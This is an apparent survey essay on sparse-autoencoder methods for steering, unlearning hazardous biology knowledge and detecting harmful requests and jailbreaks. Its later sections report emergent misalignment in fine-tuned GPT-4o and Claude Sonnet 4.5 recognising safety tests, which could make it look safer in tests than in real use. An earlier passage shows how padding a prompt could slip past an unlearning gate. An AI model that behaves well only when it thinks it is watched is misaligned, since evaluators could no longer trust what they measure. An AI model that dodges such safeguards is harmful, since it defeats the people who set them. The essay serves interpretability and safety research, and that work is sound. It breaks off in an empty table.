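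Regular expressions also suit SAEs well because they have a distinctive notation and occupy few tokens, and a piece of code either contains one or doesn't. In *sieve coding*, Karvonen, Pai and colleagues (2024) trained specialised SAEs on a billion tokens of Python code and coding instructions, using layers 8, 10 and 12 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and they advise against using these SAEs for general purposes. Success with regular expressions is little evidence of how well the method would work on a diffuse behaviour such as flattery, which has no notation of its own.

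Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) note in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that labelled data were scarce in this task. They group the study with others that rest on a single example and whose baselines vary in rigour.

Commenters suggested a simpler method. A program can recognise regular expressions in finished code, so any block that contains one could be discarded and sampled again. Another suggestion was to check the output every 100 tokens or so, rewind if a regular expression had appeared, and insert a comment telling the model not to use them. Benchify did not put the SAE system into production because it was prioritising other parts of its software.

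### Removing hazardous biology

Researchers have tested conditional clamping more thoroughly on unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model while keeping the rest. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) used the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons. They set a feature to a fixed negative value only on tokens where it was active, as in the last row of the example.

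One feature in the first-generation 2B Gemma model was active on text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation. With this feature set to zero, the model still gave the right answer to a question about antibiotic resistance in bats a probability above 0.99. With it set to about −20, the model gave a wrong answer an equally high probability. Accuracy on unrelated questions didn't fall at any value down to −30.

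Removing more of the knowledge took more features. Farrell and colleagues chose them by discarding features active on more than about 1% of tokens in ordinary Wikipedia text, then taking those most often active on hazardous biology. They compared the result with RMU, a standard method that fine-tunes the model to scramble its activations on hazardous text while leaving them nearly unchanged on other text. On Gemma 2 2B, clamping 10 to 20 features removed about as much knowledge as RMU but lowered accuracy on unrelated questions more. However, clamping raised the model's loss on ordinary web text less than RMU did.

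These side effects occurred even though the clamp applied only to tokens where a feature was active. The selection rule may explain some of them. Ten features that are each active on 1% of tokens would trigger the clamp about ten times in a 100-token passage on any subject. A large negative clamp does much more than remove the feature's contribution, so clamping even a few unrelated tokens could affect the output.

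Farrell and colleagues also tested whether the direction of the intervention mattered. They used the same features to decide when to intervene, but replaced their decoder directions with those of randomly chosen features. On Gemma 2 2B, this removed much less knowledge and raised the loss on web text more. On the older model, random directions removed just as much knowledge as the original ones, so the benefit there may have come from detecting biology and then disrupting the model in any direction.

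### What the 2025 methods changed

Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, made the gate stricter. In one version, they clamped a feature only when its activation exceeded a small positive threshold. They report that activations of exactly zero were rare, which is odd for a sparse dictionary. In another version, called Refusal Clamp, they set a separate feature, labelled as refusal, to a large negative value whenever any of the selected biology features was active.

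| Base Gemma 2 2B | Hazardous biology | Selected MMLU subjects | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 58.6% | 57.1% | 0 |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% | 0.807 |
| Clamp above a threshold | 29.9% | 55.2% | 0.796 |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% | 0.823 |

The combined score multiplies the share of MMLU performance kept by the share of hazardous knowledge lost, with both measured above the 25% expected from guessing. In Khoriaty and colleagues' results, Refusal Clamp lost 3.6 points on MMLU and RMU lost none, which contradicts their claim that Refusal Clamp has fewer side effects. Refusal Clamp has the higher combined score because it removed more hazardous knowledge. They chose its features by contrasting hazardous with safe biology, while RMU learned what to keep from general Wikipedia text. They acknowledge that this slightly favours their method on subjects close to biology.

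A larger change came with Dynamic SAE Guardrails (DSG), which Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, built around a gate for the whole prompt. They rank features by their mean squared activity on hazardous text relative to ordinary text and keep a small set, typically 10 to 20. For each prompt $x$, they then compute

$$\rho(x) = \frac{\text{number of tokens on which any selected feature is active}}{\text{number of tokens in } x}.$$

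If $\rho(x)$ is above a threshold, DSG clamps all the selected features to a large negative value on every token of the prompt. Otherwise it changes nothing. The threshold is usually the 95th percentile of $\rho(x)$ on ordinary text, so about one ordinary passage in 20 triggers the clamp. A history question with one stray biology token will usually fall below the threshold.

DSG therefore does not decide token by token whether to intervene. In a flagged prompt, it also edits tokens where the features are inactive, as in the third row of the ten-token example.

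The results below are for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. They include only questions that the original model answered correctly in every ordering of the options, so that model scores 100%. For each method, Muhamed and colleagues report the setting that removed the most hazardous knowledge while keeping at least 99% of MMLU accuracy.

| Method | Hazardous biology | Unrelated MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|
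| RMU | 50.0% | 99.5% |
| Token-level clamp of Farrell and colleagues | 59.2% | 99.0% |
| DSG | 29.6% | 99.3% |

DSG brought accuracy on the hazardous questions close to the 25% expected from guessing, with almost no loss of accuracy on the others. An ablation suggests that the prompt-level gate kept this loss small. When DSG's features were used with the older token-level clamp, strong clamping still removed the knowledge but lowered MMLU accuracy. Better feature selection separately lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions by 8% on average at the same clamp strength.

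The unrelated questions covered history, geography, computer science and human ageing. A guardrail that disabled nearly all biology could pass this test, so passing it is weak evidence that DSG spares harmless questions close to the hazardous ones. A second, more demanding benchmark required the model to forget the Harry Potter books but keep what it knew from a fan encyclopedia about them. With DSG, its score for knowledge of the books fell from 33.9 to 1.8, while its score for the encyclopedia rose slightly, from 35.3 to 37.1. RMU left knowledge of the books almost intact, at 32.6.

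In another test, Muhamed and colleagues chose features by searching their descriptions for "Biology" or "Cybersecurity", without any examples of hazardous or ordinary text. This version also beat RMU and the token-level clamp, although the researchers tried a range of thresholds to find good ones. The result is evidence for a benefit specific to SAEs, since a probe or a difference-of-means vector needs examples.

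A system whose prompt-level gate can recognise a hazardous question can also decline to answer it, without damaging the model's activations. The gate may also be easy to evade. If the features are active on 12 tokens of a 40-token question, $\rho$ is 0.3, but adding 360 tokens of unrelated text lowers it to 0.03. In *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, Wang, Li and colleagues argue more generally that existing unlearning methods, including SAE steering, lack either interpretability or a robust defence against adversarial prompts. These clamps also leave the knowledge in the weights, so anyone who has the weights can remove the clamp.

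### The same gate without an SAE

Nothing about a gate requires a dictionary. A linear probe with direction $w$ and threshold $\tau$ can switch a difference-of-means vector $v$ on and off:

$$h' = \begin{cases} h + \alpha v & \text{if } w \cdot h > \tau, \\ h & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An SAE feature's gate has the same form, because the feature is active when the dot product with its encoder direction exceeds a threshold. An SAE learns $w$ without the labelled examples that a probe needs. When labelled examples are available, a probe should make at least as good a gate, since probes detected concepts slightly better than SAE features on AxBench, even when the features were chosen with labelled data.

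Muhamed and colleagues prove that thresholding $\rho$ is optimal if the relative likelihood that a text is hazardous depends only on $\rho$ and never falls as $\rho$ rises. A probe could use other information in the activations, so the proof can't show that counting active features works better than a probe.

The fair comparison for a gated feature is therefore a gated difference-of-means vector, but the unlearning experiments don't include one. They compare SAE clamping with fine-tuning methods and other SAE methods. Farrell and colleagues recommended a comparison with steering vectors built from pairs of prompts with and without biology, but left it for later work.

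The regular-expression experiment may have come closest to the right comparison, since the researchers used their supervised directions for both detecting and steering. Marks doesn't say whether detection switched the dense steering on and off. If it did, the comparison was the right one and the SAE did better, though only on one concept and with a dataset he suspected was poor.

Heyman and Vandeputte's PSR also gates a dense vector, and at a single layer the gate helped modestly at best. So gating can help only a little even when all parts of the method are trained together.

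### Choosing which tokens to steer

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the gate in *Right Token, Right Time*. They fixed the steering direction, the strength and the share of tokens to steer, and varied only which tokens they steered. They tested the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on reducing toxicity, inducing fear and inducing sadness.

Their simplest gate, CFP, computes the dot product of each activation with the steering direction and steers the tokens least aligned with the desired behaviour. These are the most toxic tokens when the aim is to remove toxicity and the least fearful when the aim is to add fear, so the gate works for adding concepts too.

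The other new gate, CLABS, also takes recent tokens into account. If $e_t$ is the shortfall in alignment at token $t$ and $\bar{e}_t$ is a running average of recent shortfalls, CLABS steers with probability

$$p_t = p_0 + \kappa_p e_t + \kappa_i \bar{e}_t,$$

limited to between 0 and 1. The experiments use $\kappa_p = 1$ and $\kappa_i = 0.2$. A steady shortfall of 0.5 then adds 0.6 to the probability. One that is cancelled by an equal surplus on every other token adds only about 0.51 when it occurs.

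When only a few tokens could be steered, choosing them with either gate changed the behaviour two to three times as much as choosing them at random. On the emotion tasks, steering about half the tokens with CLABS had 89% to 92% of the effect of steering all of them.

The table shows results for Gemma answering ordinary instructions while steered away from toxicity. The win rate is the percentage of steered answers that a judge model preferred to the unsteered ones. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a language model, so lower values usually mean more fluent text.

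| Tokens steered | Win rate, GPT-5 mini | Win rate, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 23.0 |
| None, with a prompt instead | 42.4 | 46.3 | 23.5 |
| All | 43.2 | 44.9 | 41.2 |
| Half, at random | 50.1 | 52.3 | 30.2 |
| Half, with the lowest SAE reconstruction error | 53.4 | 54.7 | 27.0 |
| Half, chosen by CFP | 57.1 | 56.4 | 24.5 |
| Half, chosen by CLABS | 56.2 | 55.6 | 23.9 |

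Choosing tokens well clearly reduced the damage. But all the gates used the same strength, so the experiment doesn't show whether steering half the tokens is better than steering every token at a lower strength. The prompting baseline is also weak, because these base models weren't trained to follow instructions.

Eshraghi and colleagues built the shared direction from the SAE decoder directions of ten features. They expected it to be less entangled with other attributes than a difference-of-means vector, but they deliberately kept the direction fixed and didn't test this. CFP and CLABS use only a dot product with that direction and never run the SAE during generation, so both would work unchanged with a difference-of-means vector. The only gate that needs the SAE during generation selects tokens by reconstruction error, and it changed behaviour less than either CFP or CLABS.

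A direct comparison between a gated SAE feature and a probe-gated difference-of-means vector therefore still seems to be missing. Farrell and colleagues' swap with random directions suggests how to run it. One could keep the SAE's gate but replace the decoder direction with a difference-of-means vector, then keep that vector and replace the gate with a probe. If neither change increased the side effects at the same level of unlearning, the precision would come from gating itself, and the SAE would be needed only where there are no examples to train a probe.

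## DeepMind's test on harmful intent

A gate is a detector, so an SAE's value as a gate depends on how well its features detect things compared with a probe. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a direct comparison of the two at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Ordinary linear probes did better than SAE features. In the same post, they announced that the team would give SAE research a lower priority.

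The experiment tested detection, not steering. For evidence on steering, Smith and colleagues relied on AxBench, which had come out two months earlier.

### Why a few features might generalise better

An ordinary linear probe is dense, which means that it gives a weight to every number in the activation $x$. Smith and colleagues compared it with sparse probes, which give weights to only a small set $S$ of SAE features. With $z_i$ for the activity of feature $i$, the two scores are

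$$s_{\text{dense}} = w \cdot x + c, \qquad s_{\text{sparse}} = \sum_{i \in S} \beta_i z_i + c.$$

Either probe can pick up accidental correlations. If all the harmless examples come from one collection with its own formatting, a probe can score well by recognising the formatting. Such a probe will keep scoring well on new examples from the same collection but fail on out-of-distribution data, meaning data of a different kind from the training examples.

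Smith and colleagues expected sparse probes to be less prone to this. They assumed that harmful intent is a fairly simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, and that the SAE has a feature or a small cluster of features for each. A probe limited to those features could hardly rely on accidents of formatting, whereas a dense probe can use any pattern in the activation that helps.

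### How they tested it

DeepMind's researchers used the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B and read its activations at layer 20, where probing was most reliable. They had 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples. The harmful requests in the training set came from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The out-of-distribution set drew on other collections, including one of harmless requests that models often refuse by mistake.

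Smith and colleagues also disguised harmful requests with jailbreaks, using four kinds in training and keeping two others for the out-of-distribution test. Conversely, they placed alarming text inside harmless tasks, such as counting the text's words in training or repeating it in capitals in the out-of-distribution test. A disguised request counted as harmful even if the jailbreak made the model comply, so predicting refusals would not have been enough to identify harmful requests.

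### What the probes detected

The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution data. Single features did much worse and could not fit even the training data. Smith and colleagues say in their summary that fitting it took about 20 features, but elsewhere that five or more largely closed the gap. With enough features, the sparse probes were nearly perfect on familiar data but transferred distinctly worse than the dense probe to the new disguises, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicted.

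The SAEs may have been a poor fit for the task. Google had trained them on the instruction-tuned model's activations, but on ordinary web-style text formatted as user prompts, without any of the model's own chat responses. Smith and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the SAEs on chat data. In some cases the best single feature then came close to the dense probe, but overall fine-tuning closed only about half the gap. Training new SAEs entirely on chat data worked no better.

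They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ instead of the original activation. The result says more about the dictionary than the sparse probes do, because a probe on the reconstruction can use every feature:

$$w \cdot \hat{x} = w \cdot b + \sum_i z_i \,(w \cdot d_i).$$

Probing the reconstruction lowered AUROC by only 0.0018 on new in-distribution examples. On out-of-distribution data, it lowered AUROC by 0.048, or by 0.039 with a fine-tuned SAE. A drop of 0.048 from the dense probe's 0.999 leaves 0.951, so a random harmful request would score below a random harmless one in about one in 20 pairs, instead of one in 1,000. This probe was not limited to a few features, so the drop suggests that the reconstruction error contains part of the signal that transfers best.

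The test also could not have confirmed that features generalise better, because the dense probe scored almost perfectly and a sparse probe could at best have tied with it.

### How good dense probes are on other data

Other researchers have found that probes can detect harmful intent, though not always this well. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) reports AUROCs above 0.9 on both familiar data and held-out evaluations.

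*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports less favorable results. On an independent set of prompts, its probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful. A decision threshold chosen on one dataset also did not carry over to another. AUROC does not reflect this threshold problem because it depends only on how a probe ranks examples. If every score on a new dataset is 2 points higher, the AUROC stays the same, but a fixed threshold flags many more requests.

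So the 0.999 probably reflects Smith and colleagues' dataset as much as the general ability of dense probes. The 2026 study of transferred probes covered only dense probes, so we can't tell from it whether SAE features would have coped better with the harder prompts.

### Why the features may have failed

Smith and colleagues give several possible explanations and suspect that more than one applies. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would not help a sparse probe much. Or the concepts may be simple, but the SAE may have learned them badly or missed some. The dictionary may also have features for accidental correlations, such as a quirk of formatting, which a sparse probe can select as easily as a feature for violence.

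Better SAEs might fix bad or missing features. In a wider study of probing that appeared a month earlier, Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 to see whether they were improving. Newer designs did slightly better as probes, but the trend was not statistically significant.

Marks, who had welcomed the regular-expression result, objected that the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts, more than it tested SAEs. Even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly into concepts people understand, he argued, sparse probes might not generalise much better than dense ones, and the same could be true if another method supplied the concepts. He therefore saw the failure as a limitation of interpretability more broadly, in a setting where there had been little reason to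 expect interpretability to help.

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, and that it counts against SAEs if probes can do it and SAEs can't. He would have been happy with "close but worse performance", but he took the large gap to mean that the SAEs had not found the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a single concept for the model or because the SAEs were bad.

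I think Marks is right about the sparse probes, since their failure could come from sparsity alone. But his argument doesn't cover the probe on the reconstruction. A perfect SAE would reproduce the activation exactly, so a probe on its reconstruction would perform as well as one on the activation itself. The loss of 0.048 is therefore a fault of these particular SAEs, even if it explains only part of the gap.

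Another objection, from a commenter under Smith and colleagues' post, was that the model's own concept of harmful intent may differ slightly from the benchmarks' definition. An SAE that captured the model's concept exactly would then still do worse than a probe trained on the benchmarks' labels. The commenter suggested predicting something the model does later, such as whether it will refuse. That would be a fairer test for anyone interested in control, because they would want to steer the concept that drives the model's behaviour.

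### The question-mark feature

SAEs did help Smith and colleagues find flaws in their data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the features that best separated harmful requests from harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. They then found that the harmless requests included questions, while every harmful one was an instruction. They also found other giveaways, such as prompts ending in brackets, and standardised the formatting to remove them.

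The DeepMind researchers say that without the SAE they might never have noticed the problem except by reading through the examples. They acknowledge that this makes the main comparison somewhat unfair, because the SAE had helped to remove the giveaways before the final test, and the dense probe would presumably have learned to rely on them too.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and machine-written text. One feature told the two apart with an AUROC of 0.82 but was active mainly on punctuation. The machine-written texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. However, they could also find this flaw with an ordinary linear probe, which responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text.

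The SAE still had a practical advantage. Public catalogues already describe many SAE features, and an SAE can show several separate patterns in the data, whereas a probe gives only one direction to inspect. But this was a convenience that other methods could also provide.

### The same comparison on 113 datasets

Testing a single concept gives limited evidence about a method. Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether a named athlete plays basketball and whether one sentence follows from another. They mainly tested Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two classes.

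To judge whether SAEs add anything, Kantamneni and colleagues imagine a practitioner who tries several methods, picks the one with the best validation score and uses it on new data. The practitioner first chooses among five kinds of classifier trained directly on activations. The researchers then add SAE probes to the choices and check whether the test score rises.

Adding SAE probes to the options can lower the test score. Suppose a dense probe scores 0.92 in validation and 0.91 on the test, while an SAE probe scores 0.93 and 0.89. Choosing the probe with the higher validation score would then lower the test score by 0.02. With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly.

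They had expected SAEs to be more useful when training data was poor, because a built-in preference for meaningful concepts might compensate. They tried training sets with as few as two examples, sets in which only 5% of examples belonged to one class, and sets with up to half the labels deliberately corrupted. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of these settings. For the corrupted labels, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, because they couldn't rely on corrupted validation data to choose a method.

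Kantamneni and colleagues also tested eight tasks on out-of-distribution data, and SAE probes often transferred worse than logistic regression, as in DeepMind's experiment. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single feature did this with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after translation into French. They translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the feature was most active on the English version and not active at all on the French one. The feature transferred poorly because it represented something narrower than the concept they wanted, not because it relied on an accidental correlation.

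This example is also relevant to a test that Marks said he would consider fair, in which people choose which features a probe may use based on their understanding of them. Kantamneni and colleagues tried an automated version on three tasks where SAE probes had transferred badly. A language model ranked each probe's eight features by how relevant their descriptions were to the task. On two of the tasks, keeping only the most relevant feature raised the out-of-distribution AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052. Their account of the third task contradicts itself. The two gains are small compared with the losses from the change of data, so removing irrelevant features doesn't help much if the relevant ones are too narrow.

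An earlier study at Anthropic had found that SAE probes were slightly better at detecting misuse of biology. That study used each feature's highest activity anywhere in the prompt, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they switched to the highest activity, the share of datasets on which SAE probes performed better rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the dense probes still used only the last token. When the dense probes could also use the whole prompt, through a learned weighting of its tokens, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%.

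Kantamneni and colleagues caution that probing is only a proxy for the general usefulness of SAEs, and that further tuning might improve SAE probes. Their results make it unlikely that DeepMind just picked an unlucky concept, and they strengthen the case for using a probe as the gate when labelled examples are available, even if there are only a few.

### The decision to deprioritise SAE research

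Smith and colleagues wrote that their probing results were disheartening but would not have been enough alone to change course. They also considered negative results from Kantamneni and colleagues on probing, Farrell and colleagues on unlearning, and Wu and colleagues on steering. The few clear successes, including the one on regular expressions, seemed to them to come from niche or contrived settings. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find useful tasks where they beat simpler methods.

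In his exchange with Marks, Nanda listed further reasons, including features missing from the dictionary and features that often stay inactive when their concept is present. Marks accepted that such flaws count against SAEs. But he thought that when an ordinary classifier or search tool beats an SAE, it usually means the task didn't need interpretability.

Smith and colleagues thought the field had probably invested too much in SAEs, and that researchers should spend less effort on making reconstructions more accurate and more on understanding why SAEs fail at practical tasks. They did not advise everyone to stop working on SAEs, which they expected to remain useful for exploring puzzling behaviour. They said they might return to the research themselves if its main problems became easier to solve.

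Results on steering and unlearning have been less consistently negative since March 2025 because of better feature selection and prompt-level gating, but they don't show that features steer better than difference-of-means vectors.

The probing results can't answer that question, because a direction that detects a concept well can still steer badly, as linear probes did on AxBench. Another commenter under the DeepMind post recalled finding in 2023 that probes classified well but their directions were useless for steering, while difference-of-means vectors did well at both. The harmful-intent experiment didn't include a difference-of-means vector.

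### Discovering concepts instead of acting on them

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the negative results come from tasks in which someone names a concept first and then acts on it, as in detection, steering and unlearning. SAEs have done better when researchers are looking for concepts they don't already know, such as what makes people click on a headline or what a model represents while it writes a poem.

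Their main example is a method for generating hypotheses from text. It trains an SAE on numerical representations of the texts, picks out the features that predict an outcome, such as clicks, and has a language model describe them. This produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than methods without an SAE did, and human raters found them more helpful. Peng and colleagues also cite work at Anthropic in which a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the line of verse ending in that word. This suggested that the model had planned its rhyme, and intervention experiments supported that reading.

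They explain why an unreliable feature does less harm in discovery than in detection. Suppose a feature for headlines about protest is active on only 60% of such headlines. A detector built on it would miss the other 40%, but a researcher looking for hypotheses only needs it to suggest the idea of protest. The researcher can then label all the headlines by some other means and check whether protest predicts clicks.

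Their explanation for the failures in detection is less convincing. They point out that an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. That is true, but a classifier can do better with less information if what it loses is misleading. DeepMind had hoped this would happen, and experiments were needed to show that it didn't.

Peng and colleagues don't rule out that SAEs could compete when the concept is known, and they mention Arad and colleagues' work as a sign of progress. They also acknowledge that some researchers may consider steering and other work with known concepts more important. For those researchers, their argument is a substantial concession, because even when an SAE reveals an unexpected concept, a user can steer with another method, either by describing the concept in a prompt or by collecting examples and computing a difference-of-means vector.

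Labelled examples may not always be possible to collect, however. Marks put about 35% of the expected value of interpretability in finding unforeseen problems, and thought more of it lies in overseeing a model's reasoning when no data can isolate the part that matters. For example, it may be hard to build a dataset that separates a model telling people what it believes from one telling them what they already believe, because the two answers agree in most examples. A difference-of-means vector built from such data would mix the two, while an SAE might have separate features for them.

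Marks himself had demonstrated the idea on a classifier of short biographies that had come to rely on gender. He and his colleagues corrected it by removing features related to gender, without any data that separated gender from what the classifier was meant to learn. But deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, so Marks now considers the task easier than he had thought. In the same discussion, another participant doubted the problem would arise in practice if people put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

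### The team's position since then

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained the team's change of direction more fully. The team had given up its goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. It now recommended starting with the simplest methods, such as prompts, steering vectors and probes, and developing new ones only when those fail.

The team also criticised its own earlier work on SAEs. For much of 2024, it had measured progress by how accurately SAEs reconstructed activations with a given number of active features, without knowing how accurate they needed to be for any purpose. It said it had learned far more from practical tests like the one on harmful intent. Much like Peng and colleagues, it concluded that SAEs are powerful tools for discovery, but that someone who already knows what to study will do better to build a dataset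 for it. The team mentioned a counterexample in a footnote: SAEs seemed to make better classifiers of personal information, though not when the data were only in English.

In the same month, the team released new SAEs for the Gemma 3 models, covering every layer of models with up to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* confirms that fundamental research on SAEs remained a low priority. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) write in *Gemma Scope 2* that they released the SAEs in response to a surge of work using SAEs to study how models carry out complex, multi-step behaviour. Every SAE trained on a base model now has a version fine-tuned for the instruction-tuned model. This kind of training had closed half the gap on harmful intent.

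Dense probes have also been used in practice. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes", describing them as simple and boring but effective. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that its findings informed the use of probes against misuse in Google's public Gemini models. A standard linear probe was not enough, because existing designs failed when prompts were much longer than those used in training. The researchers needed both new designs and more varied training data. They got the best accuracy for the computation required by pairing the probes with a language model prompted to act as a classifier.

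## Persona and evaluation-awareness studies at OpenAI and Anthropic

DeepMind's researchers had concluded that SAEs are better for discovering concepts than for acting on known ones. In 2025, teams at OpenAI and Anthropic each used SAE features for both purposes within a single study. They looked for features that had become more active during training, then steered with them to see whether they affected behaviour such as malice or cooperation with crime. Anthropic also steered with dense vectors in the same audit. Neither company ran a controlled comparison of SAE features and dense vectors, but the studies show what researchers need before they can use each.

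### Malice learned from bad advice

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad answer can make it malicious on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Researchers first found it in models fine-tuned on insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced it at OpenAI by fine-tuning GPT-4o on thousands of wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When they asked a model trained on wrong car advice for ten ways to get money quickly, its first three ideas were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

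They scored misalignment on 44 prompts. A judge model rated how evil each answer was from 1 to 5, and ratings of 4 and 5 counted as misaligned. If an answer was garbled, off-topic, absurd or a refusal, they discarded it and sampled another.

Nobody knew in advance which concept connected car maintenance with bank robbery, so there was no obvious set of examples to build a vector from.

### How OpenAI found the toxic-persona feature

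Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of the base version of GPT-4o. They ran it on the chat model's activations for the 44 prompts, before and after fine-tuning, and computed how much each feature's average activity changed. This is a difference of means, but it compares two versions of a model on the same prompts instead of one model on two sets of examples.

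They averaged the changes over nine misaligned models and kept the 1,000 features that had risen most. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each one, adding its decoder direction at every token, scaled to 0.4 times the length of a typical activation. For the 40 features that caused the most misalignment, they tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and took the highest at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. They ended up with ten features.

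The paper ranks features by how much their activity rose. The feature that steered most strongly towards misalignment ranked 10th, and the other nine of the ten best for steering ranked between 31st and 573rd. As on AxBench, activity was a poor guide to steering, so the researchers had to test the features' effects on the output.

Feature 10 was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in web text. In chats, it responded strongly to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character without rules. Its peak activity separated these prompts from ordinary instructions with an AUROC of 0.96 and from other jailbreaks with 0.93. Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. Six of the other nine finalists were at least loosely related to sarcasm.

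### What steering changed and what it cost

Steering towards the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character. When offered a single wish, it asked for unlimited control over everyone's lives. Steering away from the feature suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The second result is more convincing because the researchers had chosen the final set of features mainly for their ability to cause misalignment in the original model.

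The toxic persona feature led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not to more factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire produced factual errors. No single feature reproduced the mixture of bad behaviour seen in any of the fine-tuned models, so the toxic persona is probably an important part of the explanation but not all of it.

In a further test, steering the original model towards the toxic persona made the wrong answers in every bad-advice dataset more likely and the answers in almost all the good-advice datasets less likely. This suggests that fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens the feature because training rewards the model for activating it, even before anything else in the model changes.

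The side effects of steering are harder to assess. The 10% limit on garbled or off-topic answers was twice the 5% limit that Wang and colleagues set when choosing checkpoints of fine-tuned models. Because they replaced incoherent answers before scoring, the misalignment score doesn't reflect this damage. They also didn't test the steered models on mathematics or general knowledge, where O'Brien and colleagues found large losses after steering refusal in Phi-3 Mini. The study provides good evidence that the feature influences misalignment, but little evidence that the influence is precise.

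Further fine-tuning worked well for repairing a misaligned model. The misalignment score of a model trained on insecure code fell to 0.1% after 35 small training steps on secure code, and to 0.5% after the same number of steps on correct health advice. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours took longer to fade or did not fully return to normal levels. Wang and colleagues did not compare steering with a prompt that tells the misaligned model to behave well.

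### A dense vector for the same behaviour

Researchers can find a direction for emergent misalignment without an SAE. Wang and colleagues describe concurrent work by Soligo and colleagues, who averaged a misaligned model's activations over its misaligned answers and subtracted the average over its aligned ones. Adding the resulting vector to an aligned model's activations made it misaligned, and removing the vector's direction from many misaligned models made them more aligned. They also built separate vectors for particular kinds of misalignment. The two teams used different models and measurements, so their results can't be ranked.

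OpenAI's comparison also implies a dense vector, which is the average activation after fine-tuning minus the average before it. This vector could be computed and used for steering without an SAE. It might be less precise than feature 10, because it would include every change that fine-tuning made, such as changes in length and format. Or it might steer better, because it would combine the toxic persona with the sarcasm features in the proportions that training produced. The study doesn't report steering with this vector.

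The SAE's clear contribution was a readable list of features. Wang and colleagues say they made progress faster with it than with simpler methods, though they give no figures for the simpler methods. They also note that their case was easy because they already knew about the misbehaviour, a judge model could readily detect it, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow.

### Directions for recognising a test

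As Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's answers in safety tests more and more often included a remark that the situation looked like a test. Models rarely misbehave in answers that contain such a remark, so they may seem safer in tests than they would be in real use. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report Anthropic released with the model in September 2025, describes an attempt to suppress the model's awareness of being tested and see how it then behaved.

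Anthropic trained an SAE on the middle layer of a model version from partway through post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. It then compared how active the SAE's features were in an early version of the model and in the final one. On misalignment tests, several of the ten features whose activity rose most were related to fake or fictional content. The feature labelled "Fake or suspicious content" had the largest rise on two of the test sets.

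The researchers steered with 14 directions in all:

| How Anthropic found the directions | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features that rose during training | 4 | Fake or suspicious content; machine-generated text |
| SAE features from other searches | 6 | Fantasy and fiction; living in a simulation or dream |
| Differences between two contrasting prompts | 4 | Testing vs. conversation; fictional vs. real scenario |

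Each contrast vector came from a single pair of prompts. For the last example, the researchers took the activation at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario." and subtracted the one at the end of "The following is a real scenario." The result is a difference-of-means vector with one example on each side, much like Turner and colleagues' "Love" minus "Hate" vector.

They steered against each direction at every token. They scaled all the SAE features to the same length, set relative to a typical activation, but multiplied the contrast vectors by a shared number, which left them with different lengths. As a control, they also steered with ten random SAE features of the same length as the chosen ones. This helps show that the chosen features did more than disrupt the model, but it is less informative about the contrast vectors because the random features don't match their lengths.

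### What suppressing awareness did

The first tests used artificial scenarios that give the model an opportunity to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence.

| Scenarios | Unsteered answers that mention a test | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, most effective direction | Misaligned actions, older Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
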